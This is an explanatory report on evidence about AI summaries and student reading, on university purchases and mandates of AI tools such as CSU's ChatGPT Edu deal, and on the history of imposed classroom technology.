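On this grouping, all readers did worse with the summary than with the passage. Only the nine-point loss among the strongest readers is unlikely to be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the summary helped weaker readers. They did gain, by 5.5 and 8 points, from the chatbot that asked questions, which kept the text and made them work on it.

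This doesn't rule out that a summary helps people who can't manage the text at all. Even the weaker group in this sample had test scores above the national average, and ACT passages are short and fairly easy by college standards. One student in Fu's course, who has dyslexia, described how ChatGPT broke down each part of a reading and gave examples of the definitions. The experiment with ACT passages can't show how useful that kind of help is.

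A quiz also can't show what a reader never finds out. Fu and colleagues noticed that students often asked the chatbot whether an article mentioned a topic instead of reading the article. A student who asks whether it covers ethics learns about ethics but misses a point about methods that she wouldn't have thought to ask about. Some students also asked about unfamiliar words that appeared in the summary but not in the text. Fu and colleagues call this an "illusion of coverage," because students feel they have read a paper after reading only the parts their questions brought up. One student said that AI helped her learn what an article was about, but that she had to read parts of it to form an opinion.

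It isn't clear whether students rely on summaries more the longer they use them. *Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* (2025), an analysis of 124 reading sessions in an undergraduate course, found that students read more passively over several weeks. Fu and colleagues studied a larger set of 239 sessions and found that students' habits hardly changed over eight weeks. Students who began by asking mostly for summaries and explanations kept doing so, even though the course readings discussed the danger of depending on AI.

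### Why two sets of experiments disagree

The best-known evidence against AI summaries is *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Melumad and Yun expected people to learn less deeply from a chatbot's summary than from a web search, because searchers have to find and combine the information themselves.

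*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments comparing the two. In one, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Half researched the topic with Google and half with ChatGPT, and everyone then wrote the advice. In another, 1,979 people typed a single query and all received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as one digest. A third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, so that the brand of the tool couldn't explain any difference in results.

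People who read the AI summaries spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter and more alike. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, rated the AI users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy.

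Even when a chatbot provides links, most people may not follow them. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only around one in four of about 800 people using a version of ChatGPT with web links clicked on any. An earlier study, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), found that students who researched a scientific question with a chatbot used less mental effort, and showed less depth, than those who used a search engine.

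Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found the opposite. In their first experiment, 193 American adults read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919, written by either ChatGPT or experts at the University of Washington. In the second, about 1,900 adults read about the strike and about student protests in California in 1968, in either a ChatGPT summary or a Wikipedia article trimmed to the same length. Readers of the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly in both experiments, by 0.48 SD, which would move an average reader to about the 68th percentile. The gain was similar across income and education levels, and whether or not people knew that AI had written the text.

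The studies disagree mostly because they compared AI summaries with different things. Karell's readers all got one finished text of the same length, so nobody had to choose sources or combine them. The AI version probably did better because its sentences were shorter and easier to read. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, the comparison group got a list of websites and had to decide what to open, what to believe and what to leave out. Readers can learn more from a clear summary than from a less clear one, but still learn less than they would by writing their own from several sources.

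The two teams also measured different things. Karell and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions, right after people finished reading, about facts that appeared in every version. Melumad and Yun mostly looked at the advice people wrote and what they said about their own learning. Someone who knew the facts but cared little about the task would have looked like a shallow learner, and paid participants writing to an imaginary friend have little reason to care. The searchers also spent more time, which may explain some of their advantage.

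Neither comparison matches a student's choice between a summary and an assigned chapter. As with a Wikipedia article, someone else has already organized the chapter's ideas, but it is so much longer than a summary that the student has to decide which ones matter, as she would when searching. Karell's results apply better to choosing between two short overviews, such as when a student needs background before a lecture. They don't show that an overview can replace a thirty-page chapter, although people may well cite them as if they did.

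### Errors and slant

Most of these experiments made it unusually easy for the AI to get the facts right. For the first Seattle summary, Karell and colleagues gave ChatGPT the five questions readers would have to answer, along with the answers. Etkin and colleagues had the model work from the passage, and found no invented content when they checked its replies. A student who uploads her chapter creates similar conditions, but if she types only a book's title, the chatbot may have to rely on whatever it learned about the book in training.

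Summaries of web pages are less reliable. PsyPost, the site that published Hedrih's article, also reports a study in which more than 10 percent of the factual claims in Google's AI search summaries were not supported by the cited sources. An unsupported claim can still be true, but at that rate a summary with 20 claims would contain about two that the reader couldn't verify from its sources.

Students can catch some of these errors if they have read the text, but they are unlikely to look for them if they haven't. Only six of the 4,929 messages in the English trial questioned whether the chatbot could be trusted. Omissions are even harder to notice. One student in Fu's course said that AI "tends to lose important information" when it shortens long material. She could know this only because she had some idea of what the original contained.

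Karell and colleagues also tested politically slanted text. They gave ChatGPT a set of conservative or liberal answers to questions from a national opinion survey and had it write about the same two events from that point of view. Readers of either slanted version still did better on the factual questions than readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative version did slightly better than readers of the neutral one.

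This is reassuring only about learning facts. Every version contained the answers to the questions, so a slanted summary was unlikely to lower scores unless readers stopped paying attention. The researchers didn't report whether the slant changed readers' opinions of the strike. A student could get full marks on the quiz and still believe that the summary's view of the strikers was the only one, which in a history or politics course may be a more serious mistake than getting a fact wrong. Assigned texts have slants too, but an instructor has usually chosen them knowingly and can discuss them in class.

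### The missing experiment

These trials compare readers with other readers, or with people doing research. None has a group that read nothing, although that is the realistic alternative to a summary for many students. In Hoeft's study, only about a quarter of the students could show that they had done the reading.

The missing experiment would randomly assign students in a real course to four groups. For one chapter, the first group would read nothing, the second would read an AI summary, and the third would read the whole chapter in a supervised room, to confirm that they read it. The fourth would get the chapter as ordinary homework. Everyone would attend the same lecture and take the same closed-book test a month later, with separate questions on the main ideas, the details and the connections between them. To reliably detect a difference of 0.2 SD between any two groups, the researchers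 would need about 390 students in each, or nearly 1,600 in all. A fifth group could read the summary and then the chapter, to test the claim that summaries prepare students to read.

A school needs to know what share of a chapter's benefit students get from reading its summary. Switching a whole class to the summary raises average learning only if that share is larger than the proportion of students who would have read the chapter.

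Etkin's figures allow a rough estimate of that share, but it depends heavily on how the missing group, people who read nothing, would have scored. Participants scored 62.4 percent with the summary and 68.8 percent with the passage. If non-readers would have scored 25 percent, the average from guessing among four options, the summary provided about 85 percent of the benefit of reading. But good test-takers can often rule out wrong answers without reading, and some questions came with an excerpt. If non-readers would have scored 50 percent, the share falls to about 66 percent. Both estimates come from short passages and a quiz minutes later, and the share could be much lower for a thirty-page chapter after a month.

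To measure the practice students lose in reading difficult prose, the researchers would have to keep the groups separate for a whole term and then give everyone an unfamiliar text to read without AI.

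## Why administrators mandate AI tools and why faculty object

A professor who wants her students to read the whole chapter can forbid AI summaries in her own course, or write a quiz that makes them useless. She has far less say when her university gives every student a chatbot. Since 2025, American universities have signed many deals to provide chatbots to all their students. Many professors object, some to AI itself and others to how their universities adopted it.

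A university that buys a chatbot for everyone hasn't strictly mandated its use, but the purchase still affects every course, because no professor can assume that her students lack the tool. OpenAI's largest deal with a university is its sale to California State University (CSU). Ohio State University, by contrast, requires its undergraduates to learn to use AI.

### A purchase and a requirement

California State University (CSU) has 22 campuses, more than 470,000 students and about 63,000 faculty and staff. In February 2025 it announced that it would become the country's first and largest "AI-powered university system" and gave everyone ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions with more features than the free one. According to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), CSU paid OpenAI $17 million without inviting competing bids.

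That contract lasted 18 months. In May 2026, CSU renewed it for three years at $13 million a year (Local News Matters, 2026), about 15 percent more than before. Roughly 47 percent of staff and students had activated their accounts by September, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026).

The University of California, a separate system with about 300,000 students, made a similar purchase in November 2026. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the deal covers all students and faculty, and The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026) puts the price at $1.2 million a year. That is less than a tenth of what CSU pays, so unless the two contracts cover very different services, CSU probably could have bargained harder.

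Ohio State announced its AI Fluency initiative in June 2025. Every undergraduate, starting with the class of 2029, must take a course on generative AI and a series of workshops, according to Insight Into Academia's *Ohio State Makes AI Fluency a Graduation Requirement for Undergraduates*. By February 2026 the university's colleges had also drawn up their own plans for how students will build AI skills within each major, according to an update from Ohio State University (2026).

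### The administrators' case

California State University's first argument for providing AI tools was equal access. *CSU announces landmark public-private initiative* promises "equitable access to cutting-edge tools" on every campus. Some professors agree. Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at the Chico campus, told NPR that without a shared subscription the university would be "systematically advantaging students with more financial resources."

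Administrators also say that one contract protects data better than thousands of personal accounts. San Diego State University's *SDSU enhances AI leadership with rollout of OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu* (2025) advertised the tool as private, secure and free to users. Justus and his colleague Nik Janos argue that without it, people would put personal information and unpublished research into less secure products.

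Both arguments depend on people using the university's version, and most students didn't. In CSU's survey of fall 2025, about 84 percent of students said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those used CSU's version, and the vast majority used the free one. So roughly one student in five had the extra features and stronger data protection that CSU was paying for. Some may not have known about the university's version, and others may have preferred an account their university couldn't control. Use has probably risen since, but an activated account means only that someone logged in once.

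The cost per person looks low. Thirteen million dollars a year for 533,000 people is about $24 each, or $52 per activated account. A personal ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month when CSU signed the first contract, so the same money would have bought a full year for about 54,000 people. The system-wide deal is therefore cheaper than individual subscriptions only if more than about one person in ten needs the paid features rather than the free version.

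Administrators most often argue that AI tools prepare students for work. Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, told NPR that "AI literacy is becoming part of career readiness." Ohio State's president at the time of its announcement predicted that AI would affect "every job, in every industry," according to Pulse 2.0's *Ohio State University*. His successor, Ravi Bellamkonda, wants graduates to be "bilingual" in their major and in using AI within it. Many graduates will probably need these skills, but neither university has offered evidence that a required course or a campus subscription improves students' chances of getting a job. Most students teach themselves to use a chatbot, so a course has to teach something more, such as how to check an answer in their field.

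Finally, CSU expects AI to save staff time. Clark said in the announcement that the university must give students AI skills and change its own practices. Researchers have tested the time-saving claim in randomized trials.

Administrators had other motives too. An internal CSU document from December 2024, which NPR obtained, called a partnership with OpenAI "a huge branding opp[ortunity]." The document helps explain why faculty doubted the public reasons, though those reasons may still be true.

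### What faculty say against it

The most common objection concerns learning. Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State University, told NPR that offering students a chatbot that lets them take shortcuts is "cheating our students out of an education." By March 2026, more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition she co-wrote against renewing CSU's contract (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*). The petition describes ChatGPT Edu as "not designed, trained, or optimized for education."

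The evidence on students gives this objection some support. ChatGPT Edu is mainly a general-purpose chatbot, and students in the Turkish math trial and the Chinese county learned less when they used such chatbots to do their work. But most CSU students already had the free version of ChatGPT, which is enough to outsource an essay. The purchase may have made outsourcing a little easier or made it seem more acceptable, but canceling the contract wouldn't end it.

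Professors at the University of California told administrators that the university's AI deal could look like an endorsement of AI "in all courses," The College Fix reports. A professor who bans AI then has to explain to students why they can't use something the university gave them. Faculty also object on safety grounds. Lawsuits in California claim that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological harm. Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State, says California State University implies that ChatGPT is "fine and safe to use" by handing it out.

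Adapting to AI also takes work that universities may not plan for. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* reports that CSU's announcement surprised faculty and students, who had to work out for themselves how to use AI ethically. Many professors replaced take-home work with in-class exams, and others tried unreliable AI-detection software. The Cal State Student Association complained that some professors encouraged AI while others penalized any sign of it, which left students confused and afraid. CSU's chief financial officer promised more training and clearer guidance when the university renewed the contract, more than a year after the tool arrived. Ohio State University says it planned for some of this work in advance, with a fund for instructors who redesign their courses.

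Faculty also object to the spending because CSU is making cuts. An article published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) contrasts the first contract with a plan at San Francisco State to lay off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track faculty and increase the teaching load of those who stay. CSU faces $144 million in cuts. The $13 million a year for ChatGPT is about 9 percent of that, enough to save some jobs but not to prevent most of the cuts.

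Professors also fear that AI will replace them or weaken their skills. Clark says CSU won't use AI to teach classes, but the faculty union backed a bill to bar the university from replacing faculty with generative AI, and by June 2026 the bill was close to reaching the governor. CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) found few examples of CSU trying to replace faculty this way. The fear of losing skills, often called deskilling, applies even if no one is laid off. In *Efficient ≠ Good*, the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner argues that teachers come to understand their subject and their students by choosing examples and anticipating misconceptions. A teacher who hands her preparation to AI would lose that understanding, much as a student who outsources her homework loses practice.

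### Refusing AI or objecting to how it arrived

Kenney wants refusal to be "a position that's on the table." Several of the CSU professors who opposed the contract said they objected to chatbots in education, not to all AI. Taiyo Inoue, who teaches math at the maritime academy, shares the concerns about errors and mental health but supports the deal because he wants faculty to help shape how the university uses AI.

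The California State University (CSU) survey gives the best idea of how common each attitude is. CSU invited all of its students, faculty and staff to take part, and about 18 percent did. More than 6,000 of the 94,000 respondents were faculty (infoDOCKET, 2026). The table combines results from NPR and CSU's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026).

| CSU faculty who answered the survey, fall 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
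| Use AI to develop course materials | 55% |
| Say AI has had a positive effect on their work | 56% |
| Say AI has had a negative effect on their work | 52% |
| Doubt that AI benefits education overall | 59% |
| Worry about AI's effect on creativity | 82% |
| Worry about AI's effect on job security | 78% |
| Encourage or require AI in their courses | 25% |
| Are neutral about AI in their courses | 28% |
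| Discourage or forbid AI in their courses | 40% |

Many of the skeptics use AI themselves. If the same people answered every question, at least 14 percent of faculty both prepare course materials with AI and doubt that it benefits education, because those two shares, 55 and 59 percent, add up to 114 percent. The overlap is probably much larger. By the same reasoning, at least 8 percent of faculty reported both good and bad effects on their own work.

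Most of the faculty who responded have serious doubts about AI, but only 18 percent forbid it in their courses, and some of those may use it outside class. The respondents chose to take part, and faculty with no interest in AI may have ignored the invitation. The pattern seems similar in schools, where about six in ten American teachers already use AI tools.

The survey had no question about the contract, so it doesn't show how many professors would have spent the money on ChatGPT. Clark told NPR that the survey shows strong support for AI and that the petition doesn't represent the community. Opponents can point to the 59 percent who doubt AI's benefits. The petition doesn't measure faculty support for the purchase either. Its 1,600 signatures are a tiny share of half a million people, but most of those people may never have seen it.

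There is better evidence that faculty had little influence on the first contract. According to California State University's *Reimagining AI in Higher Education*, an advisory committee on generative AI had been meeting since January 2024, but the university added a subcommittee on privacy, security and procurement only in April 2025, two months after it announced the deal. Clark says the committee, which includes students, faculty and staff, unanimously recommended the 2026 renewal. Critics who say that CSU decided without them therefore have a stronger case about 2025 than about 2026, although a committee that administrators set up isn't the same as a faculty vote.

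Professors elsewhere make the same complaint. When the AAUP surveyed about 500 of its members in December 2024, 71 percent said administrators led the discussions about introducing AI and sought little meaningful input from faculty, staff or students. Members who answer such a survey are probably more critical than the average professor, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a majority.

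Some Ohio State professors seemed to accept the aim of teaching students to use AI but doubt the result. Chris Coleman, who teaches art, supported the aim but wasn't sure whether AI would become a helpful tool or a creative crutch, according to WYSU's *Ohio State University faculty skeptical, but hopeful about new AI education initiative* (2025). A requirement to learn about AI can also leave room for critics. Jennifer Trainor, who teaches English at San Francisco State, teaches students about AI without endorsing it by having them draft by hand in class, edit with AI, and evaluate the changes. Ohio State's requirement includes hands-on use, according to Nolan's *Ohio State University is requiring every student to use AI in class* (2025), and would be harder to reconcile with a student's ethical refusal to use AI.

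### What the theory of technology acceptance leaves out

The main theory of why people adopt new tools at work is the technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. It explains adoption by two beliefs, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks the tool will improve her performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how little effort she expects it to take. These beliefs shape her intention to use the tool, and the intention leads to use. Ease of use also makes a tool seem more useful because it saves time for other work.

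Davis tested how perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use relate to use in two studies with 152 people. Usefulness had a correlation with use of 0.63 in one study and 0.85 in the other, while ease of use had correlations of 0.45 and 0.59. People will apparently put up with an awkward tool if it helps them, but have little interest in an easy tool that doesn't. Davis relied on people's own reports of their current or expected use, which probably made the correlations look stronger than they were.

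Administrators who believed this theory would show teachers that a tool saves them time and then train them to use it. If that worked, a mandate would be unnecessary. But the best argument for a short compulsory trial is probably that people can't judge a tool they have never tried, and some would change their minds if they had to try it. A requirement also lets a university teach every student the same basic rules, which the CSU students said they lacked.

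Compulsion weakens the theory, partly because use is a fair sign of acceptance only when people can choose. When they can't, it shows only that they complied. In the compulsory Tennessee sessions, nearly every student wrote to Khanmigo at some point, but students seldom asked it a question about the math. A university that counts logins, or courses with an AI assignment, could likewise mistake its professors' compliance for acceptance.

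Pressure also changes people's intentions without changing their beliefs. In 2000, Viswanath Venkatesh and Davis tested an expanded model in four organizations, two of which required staff to use a new system. Expectations from bosses and colleagues directly raised people's intention to use the system only where it was required, and that effect faded with experience. A mandate may therefore get a tool into courses for a semester or two, after which its usefulness matters more.

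The original model's most important limitation for schools is that it includes only whether the tool helps the person using it. A professor may find ChatGPT easy to use and very good at writing exam questions, and still oppose the purchase because she thinks it stops her students from learning to write. The model would classify her as likely to accept the tool. It also leaves out the beliefs that faculty should decide how to teach and that the money should have gone to her colleagues' salaries. Better training can't resolve these objections because they don't come from a lack of skill.

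### Whether AI saves teachers time

There is strong evidence from England on how ChatGPT affects lesson preparation time. In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) studied 259 science teachers at 68 schools during ten weeks of the 2024 summer term. They randomly assigned half of the schools to use ChatGPT, with an online guide, when preparing lessons for pupils aged about 11 to 13. Teachers at the other schools agreed not to use generative AI for those lessons. In weeks six to ten, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, 31 percent less than the 81.5 minutes the others spent.

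The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* gives this result a high security rating, but teachers recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in. The saving is also surprisingly large for how little they used ChatGPT. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers taught these classes for about five hours a week and used ChatGPT for around a third of the lessons. If lessons lasted an hour, they saved about 15 minutes on each lesson in which they used it, yet the comparison group spent an average of only 16 minutes preparing a lesson. This may be because teachers used ChatGPT mostly for lessons that needed new material, or because they recorded less time than they spent.

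A panel of science teachers who didn't know how each resource had been made found no difference in quality. But the panel saw fewer resources than the researchers had hoped, and teachers chose which ones to send. The trial didn't measure what pupils learned.

Saving 25 minutes a week adds up to about 16 hours over a 39-week school year, and a teacher who used ChatGPT with all her classes could save several times that. Professors who have to redesign their courses because of AI may save no time at first. If a professor spent ten hours replacing take-home essays with in-class writing, she would need about 24 weeks to recover that time at 25 minutes a week.

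### Trials of AI that drafts feedback

AI feedback tools have produced more feedback but have not clearly saved time. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) tested one with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students in a university machine learning course. Comments on students' work were optional, and assistants often skipped them. For a random selection of answers, the assistant saw an AI-written draft comment after grading and could send, edit or ignore it.

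The AI drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points and made comments about 40 characters longer. Students rated these comments as useful as those written without a draft. But the assistants spent about ten seconds more per answer on feedback, because they wrote more comments and still had to check each draft. The number of comments fell over the semester both with and without AI. The drafts would therefore help students who had been getting no comments, but not a manager who wanted to shorten the assistants' hours.

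*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in an American economics course with 354 students. The program looked for gaps in an essay and suggested a question to the teaching assistant. If a student discussed only how a tax affects consumers, it might suggest asking who bears the tax's burden. Walker and colleagues report that assistants with the program gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time.

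The students' revised essays were 0.50 SD better, but their scores on a later test were no different. Revising was close to assisted performance, because students could follow a detailed list of what was missing. They may have learned something the test didn't cover, but the trial doesn't show that better comments lead to more learning.

### When weaker teachers use AI

Tutor CoPilot, an assistant for human tutors who teach by text chat, gives the most encouraging result for less skilled staff. Students never see it. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button to get three suggested replies, based on how experienced teachers respond, then choose one, edit it or ask for another approach. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave it to about half of 783 tutors, who taught math to 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern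 United States.

Over about seven weeks, students passed the short test at the end of a session 66 percent of the time if their tutor had the tool and 62 percent of the time if their tutor did not. Among students of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56 to 65 percent, about the same as for students of better tutors without the tool. Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise such as "good job" less often. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

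The researchers had planned to use the year-end math test as their main outcome. They found no significant gain on it, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting one because students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool. They estimate that a full year with Tutor CoPilot might add 0.024 SD, about a quarter of the typical effect in education trials. This gain is very small but may still be worth the price.

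The Turkish trial of AI for teachers in Walker and colleagues' review had the opposite result for weaker teachers. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth studied 193 teachers and 2,816 students in a chain of private middle and high schools for ten weeks in spring 2025. Some teachers, chosen at random, got a chatbot customized to the national curriculum. Their students' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 SD, and the students found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Average exam scores didn't change. Among students of lower-performing teachers, scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD, according to Kirschner's account of the paper.

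In about two-thirds of their conversations with the chatbot, the teachers asked for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. The median conversation had only two prompts, so most teachers accepted the chatbot's output with little revision. In *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026), Sungu says that teachers who use AI-generated material lose their personal voice. He suspects that stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft while weaker ones use it as it is.

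The researchers didn't observe lessons or examine the materials, so these explanations are guesses. They judged teachers by their students' earlier marks, so the "weaker" teachers may have had weaker classes, and those students may have depended more on a lesson that suited them. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measures the effect of this chatbot compared with whatever they would have used anyway. Outsiders administered the standardized exams, which rules out easier or harsher grading. However, many students scored near the top, which would have made gains among the strongest hard to detect.

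The two trials differ in how much thinking the tool left to the teacher. Tutor CoPilot's suggestions applied to one student's mistake, and the tutor had to choose between them while the student waited. The Turkish chatbot could produce the whole lesson in advance. This difference would fit the evidence that students seem to learn more from asking AI to explain than from having it do the work. But the trials also differ in country, setting and type of test, and Tutor CoPilot's gains came on a quiz right after the session. The English teachers also rarely refined their prompts, but the panel rated their materials as highly as everyone else's.

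Teachers' opinions of AI change as they use it. In a trial in Turkey, teachers who had already used AI a lot became more pessimistic about its effect on learning, while those who had used it little became more optimistic. A survey taken soon after a university buys a chatbot may therefore reach many professors when they are most enthusiastic.

ChatGPT Edu is closer to the Turkish chatbot than to Tutor CoPilot. More than half of the CSU faculty who answered the survey already use AI to develop course materials. Professors may judge those materials better than the weaker Turkish teachers did, since professors are usually experts in what they teach. CSU could test this by giving randomly chosen departments training and time to revise AI-written materials, then comparing their students' motivation and exam scores with those of students in other departments.

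## What happened when schools imposed or banned classroom technology

If few professors at California State University end up teaching with ChatGPT Edu, administrators and faculty could disagree over whether the cause was stubborn faculty or a tool that never suited their courses. School districts and universities have had this argument before. In several cases, there is enough evidence to tell whether teachers refused a tool that worked or the tool or the planning would have failed even with the most willing staff.

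### iPads for every student in Los Angeles

In June 2013, the school board of the Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) approved a contract with Apple as the first step in a $1.3 billion plan to give every teacher and student a device. The iPads came with math and English lessons from the publisher Pearson. The district hired the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit, to evaluate the program. According to the resulting report, *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014), the district hired a project director in July and began handing out iPads in August. By September, 185 students at three high schools had got around the web filter by deleting the software that controlled their devices, and the district took the iPads back from everyone at those schools.

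The district paid with public construction bonds, which could buy devices but not textbooks or teacher training. Apple and Pearson provided two or three days of training before the school year, and fewer than half of the teachers who received an iPad attended, according to EdSurge's *Only 1 of 245 LAUSD Classrooms Using Pearson Package* (2014).

By September 2014, the district had spent about $61 million on 30,490 students and 1,360 teachers, or roughly $1,900 per person. When evaluators observed 245 classrooms that May, iPads were in use in 48 percent of them, or about 118, according to LA School Report. Education Week (2014) reports that only one of the 245 classrooms was using the Pearson lessons.

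Staff at nearly every school told the evaluators that the curriculum Pearson had promised wasn't available during the year. The app had no high school math and lacked parts of the English course, and some teachers thought the lessons weren't rigorous enough. Low attendance at the training is therefore weak evidence that teachers resisted the program. They could hardly have resisted lessons they didn't have, and about half of the classrooms used the device in some way.

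The district stopped buying under the Apple contract in August 2014, and federal investigators looked into how it had chosen the vendors (Herold (2015), in *A Hard Look at L.A.'s Troubled Digital Learning Initiative*). The superintendent, John Deasy, resigned that October. The district later recovered about $6.4 million in a settlement over the software, and prosecutors closed the investigation without charges. District officials said they had expected the evaluators' criticisms and were already dealing with them (Romo (2014), in *LAUSD says concerns cited in iPad report were expected*).

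The second year is a better test of whether teachers were the problem, because the district fixed some of its mistakes. Margolin, Heppen and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative*, found more training, more technical support and more frequent use than in the first year. But some schools didn't get their devices until January or February, and the delays discouraged some teachers from planning lessons around the devices. In 27 schools, only the teachers had iPads, because the district had suspended its purchases. Forty percent of the elementary schools in the program fell short of the district's own bandwidth standard.

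Teachers with working devices mostly used them to show something to the whole class, such as an assignment on a screen, which requires only one device. Students did interactive work in only about a third of the classrooms. Margolin and colleagues concluded that teachers used the technology often, but not in ways that changed teaching.

### Outside online courses at San José State

At San José State University, part of the California State system, faculty openly refused after the president, Mohammad Qayoumi, made agreements with the online course providers edX and Udacity. Results differed from course to course.

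In fall 2012 an electrical engineering instructor had students watch edX lectures at home and solve problems in class. About nine in ten passed, compared with fewer than six in ten in earlier terms. The instructor's university then wanted its philosophy department to try an edX course on justice by Harvard's Michael Sandel, but the department declined. In an open letter to Sandel in April 2013, its professors wrote that they had no teaching problem that his course would solve. They feared that universities would use such courses to replace professors and that poorer students would end up watching videos of richer students' classes.

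San José State faculty helped write Udacity's courses in remedial math, algebra and statistics, which cost students $150 each. Inside Higher Ed reported in July 2013 that pass rates were no higher than 51 percent in any of the three courses, compared with at least 74 percent in the ordinary versions. The university paused the program. The comparison put the online courses at a disadvantage, since their students included high schoolers and people who had already failed remedial math. Pass rates rose in the summer, but about half of those students already had a college degree.

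Faculty resistance can't explain the poor Udacity results, because the faculty who taught those subjects cooperated. It explains only why the philosophy students never got Sandel's course, and nobody knows how they would have done with it. The engineering instructor wanted to teach with videos, which may have mattered as much as the videos themselves.

### The chatbot from AllHere

Los Angeles tried again on March 20, 2024, when the district launched Ed, a chatbot that was supposed to give each student and parent advice on grades, attendance and assignments. A startup called AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million, of which the district had paid about $3 million. Within three months AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off. The company went bankrupt that summer.

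In November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. According to the indictment, she told them that the company had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned only about $11,000. The charges concern investors, not the district, but they suggest that customers who examined the company's accounts more closely might also have seen warning signs.

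Teachers had no time to resist or adopt Ed. People interviewed for LAist's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* thought districts could avoid much of the regret over such deals by asking vendors basic questions and insisting on answers in plain English. According to the article, administrators don't always do this, for reasons such as staff shortages and a fear of missing out.

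### Why teachers use some machines and ignore others

The historian Larry Cuban described the same pattern as the iPad program's in *Teachers and Machines* (1986), which follows film, radio, television and early computers through American classrooms from 1920 on. Thomas Edison predicted in 1922 that motion pictures would largely replace textbooks. With each new machine, enthusiasts promised a similar revolution, researchers found that it could teach about as well as a teacher, most teachers used it only occasionally, and the enthusiasts blamed the teachers.

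Cuban thought the teachers usually had good reasons. A teacher has to keep thirty students attentive and get through the syllabus on time, so she adopts tools that are simple, reliable, and useful for a problem she already has. Chalkboards and textbooks met that standard, but a film projector that she had to reserve, carry down the hall and thread often didn't. In American Samoa in the 1960s, the governor went further than any American district and made televised lessons the core of the school day. By the end of the 1970s, television had become a supplement that teachers could choose to use.

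The iPads fit this account well. Showing an assignment on a screen solved a daily problem for teachers, but individual lessons that might not load gave them a new one.

Critics of this view think it excuses teachers too easily. If every tool that teachers ignore must have been unsuited to their work, no evidence could show that teachers were at fault. A tool that suits teachers' work may also be bad for their students. The Turkish teachers who got a lesson-planning chatbot adopted it readily because it wrote their materials, but their students enjoyed the courses less.

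The sociologist Henry Jay Becker tested Cuban's argument in *Is Larry Cuban Right?* (2000), using a 1998 survey of more than 4,000 teachers. He agreed that most teachers of academic subjects seldom had students use computers. But use was common among teachers who had several computers in their own classroom, knew how to use them, had a schedule that left room for them, and liked students to work on projects. A school can change the first three conditions, but it can't change the last, a belief about teaching, by buying something. Keen teachers may also have been the ones who asked for the computers, so the survey doesn't prove that providing these conditions would lead teachers to use computers more.

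### A laptop program that lasted

Maine's laptop mandate came closest to meeting Becker's conditions. In 2000 the state's governor, Angus King, proposed buying a laptop for every seventh grader, and many people in the state opposed the idea. Nine schools tried the laptops first. In fall 2002 the state gave them to seventh graders and their teachers across Maine, and a year later it added eighth graders. It also paid for training and had a teacher in each school lead the program.

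In 2013 a new governor, Paul LePage, picked an HP laptop as the state's preferred device but let schools order others at the state's price. More than 90 percent of the devices schools ordered came from Apple. The program was still running twenty years after it began.

It is much less clear that students learned more. David Silvernail and Aaron Gritter of the University of Southern Maine reported in 2007 that eighth graders' scores on the state writing test had risen by about a third of an SD between 2000 and 2005. They had no comparison group, so other changes in those years may have caused part of the gain. In 2017 NPR reported that the state's test scores had not measurably increased overall. Maine does show that teachers will keep using technology a governor imposed on them, at least if it works and they get help with it.

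### What trials show about training and class time

Trials of practice software give more direct evidence of what administrators can do. The median American user of Khan Academy practices for a few hours a year, according to Oreopoulos and Low. In their Tennessee trial, students actively enrolled in the remedial sessions practiced for more than 45 minutes a week in the second year.

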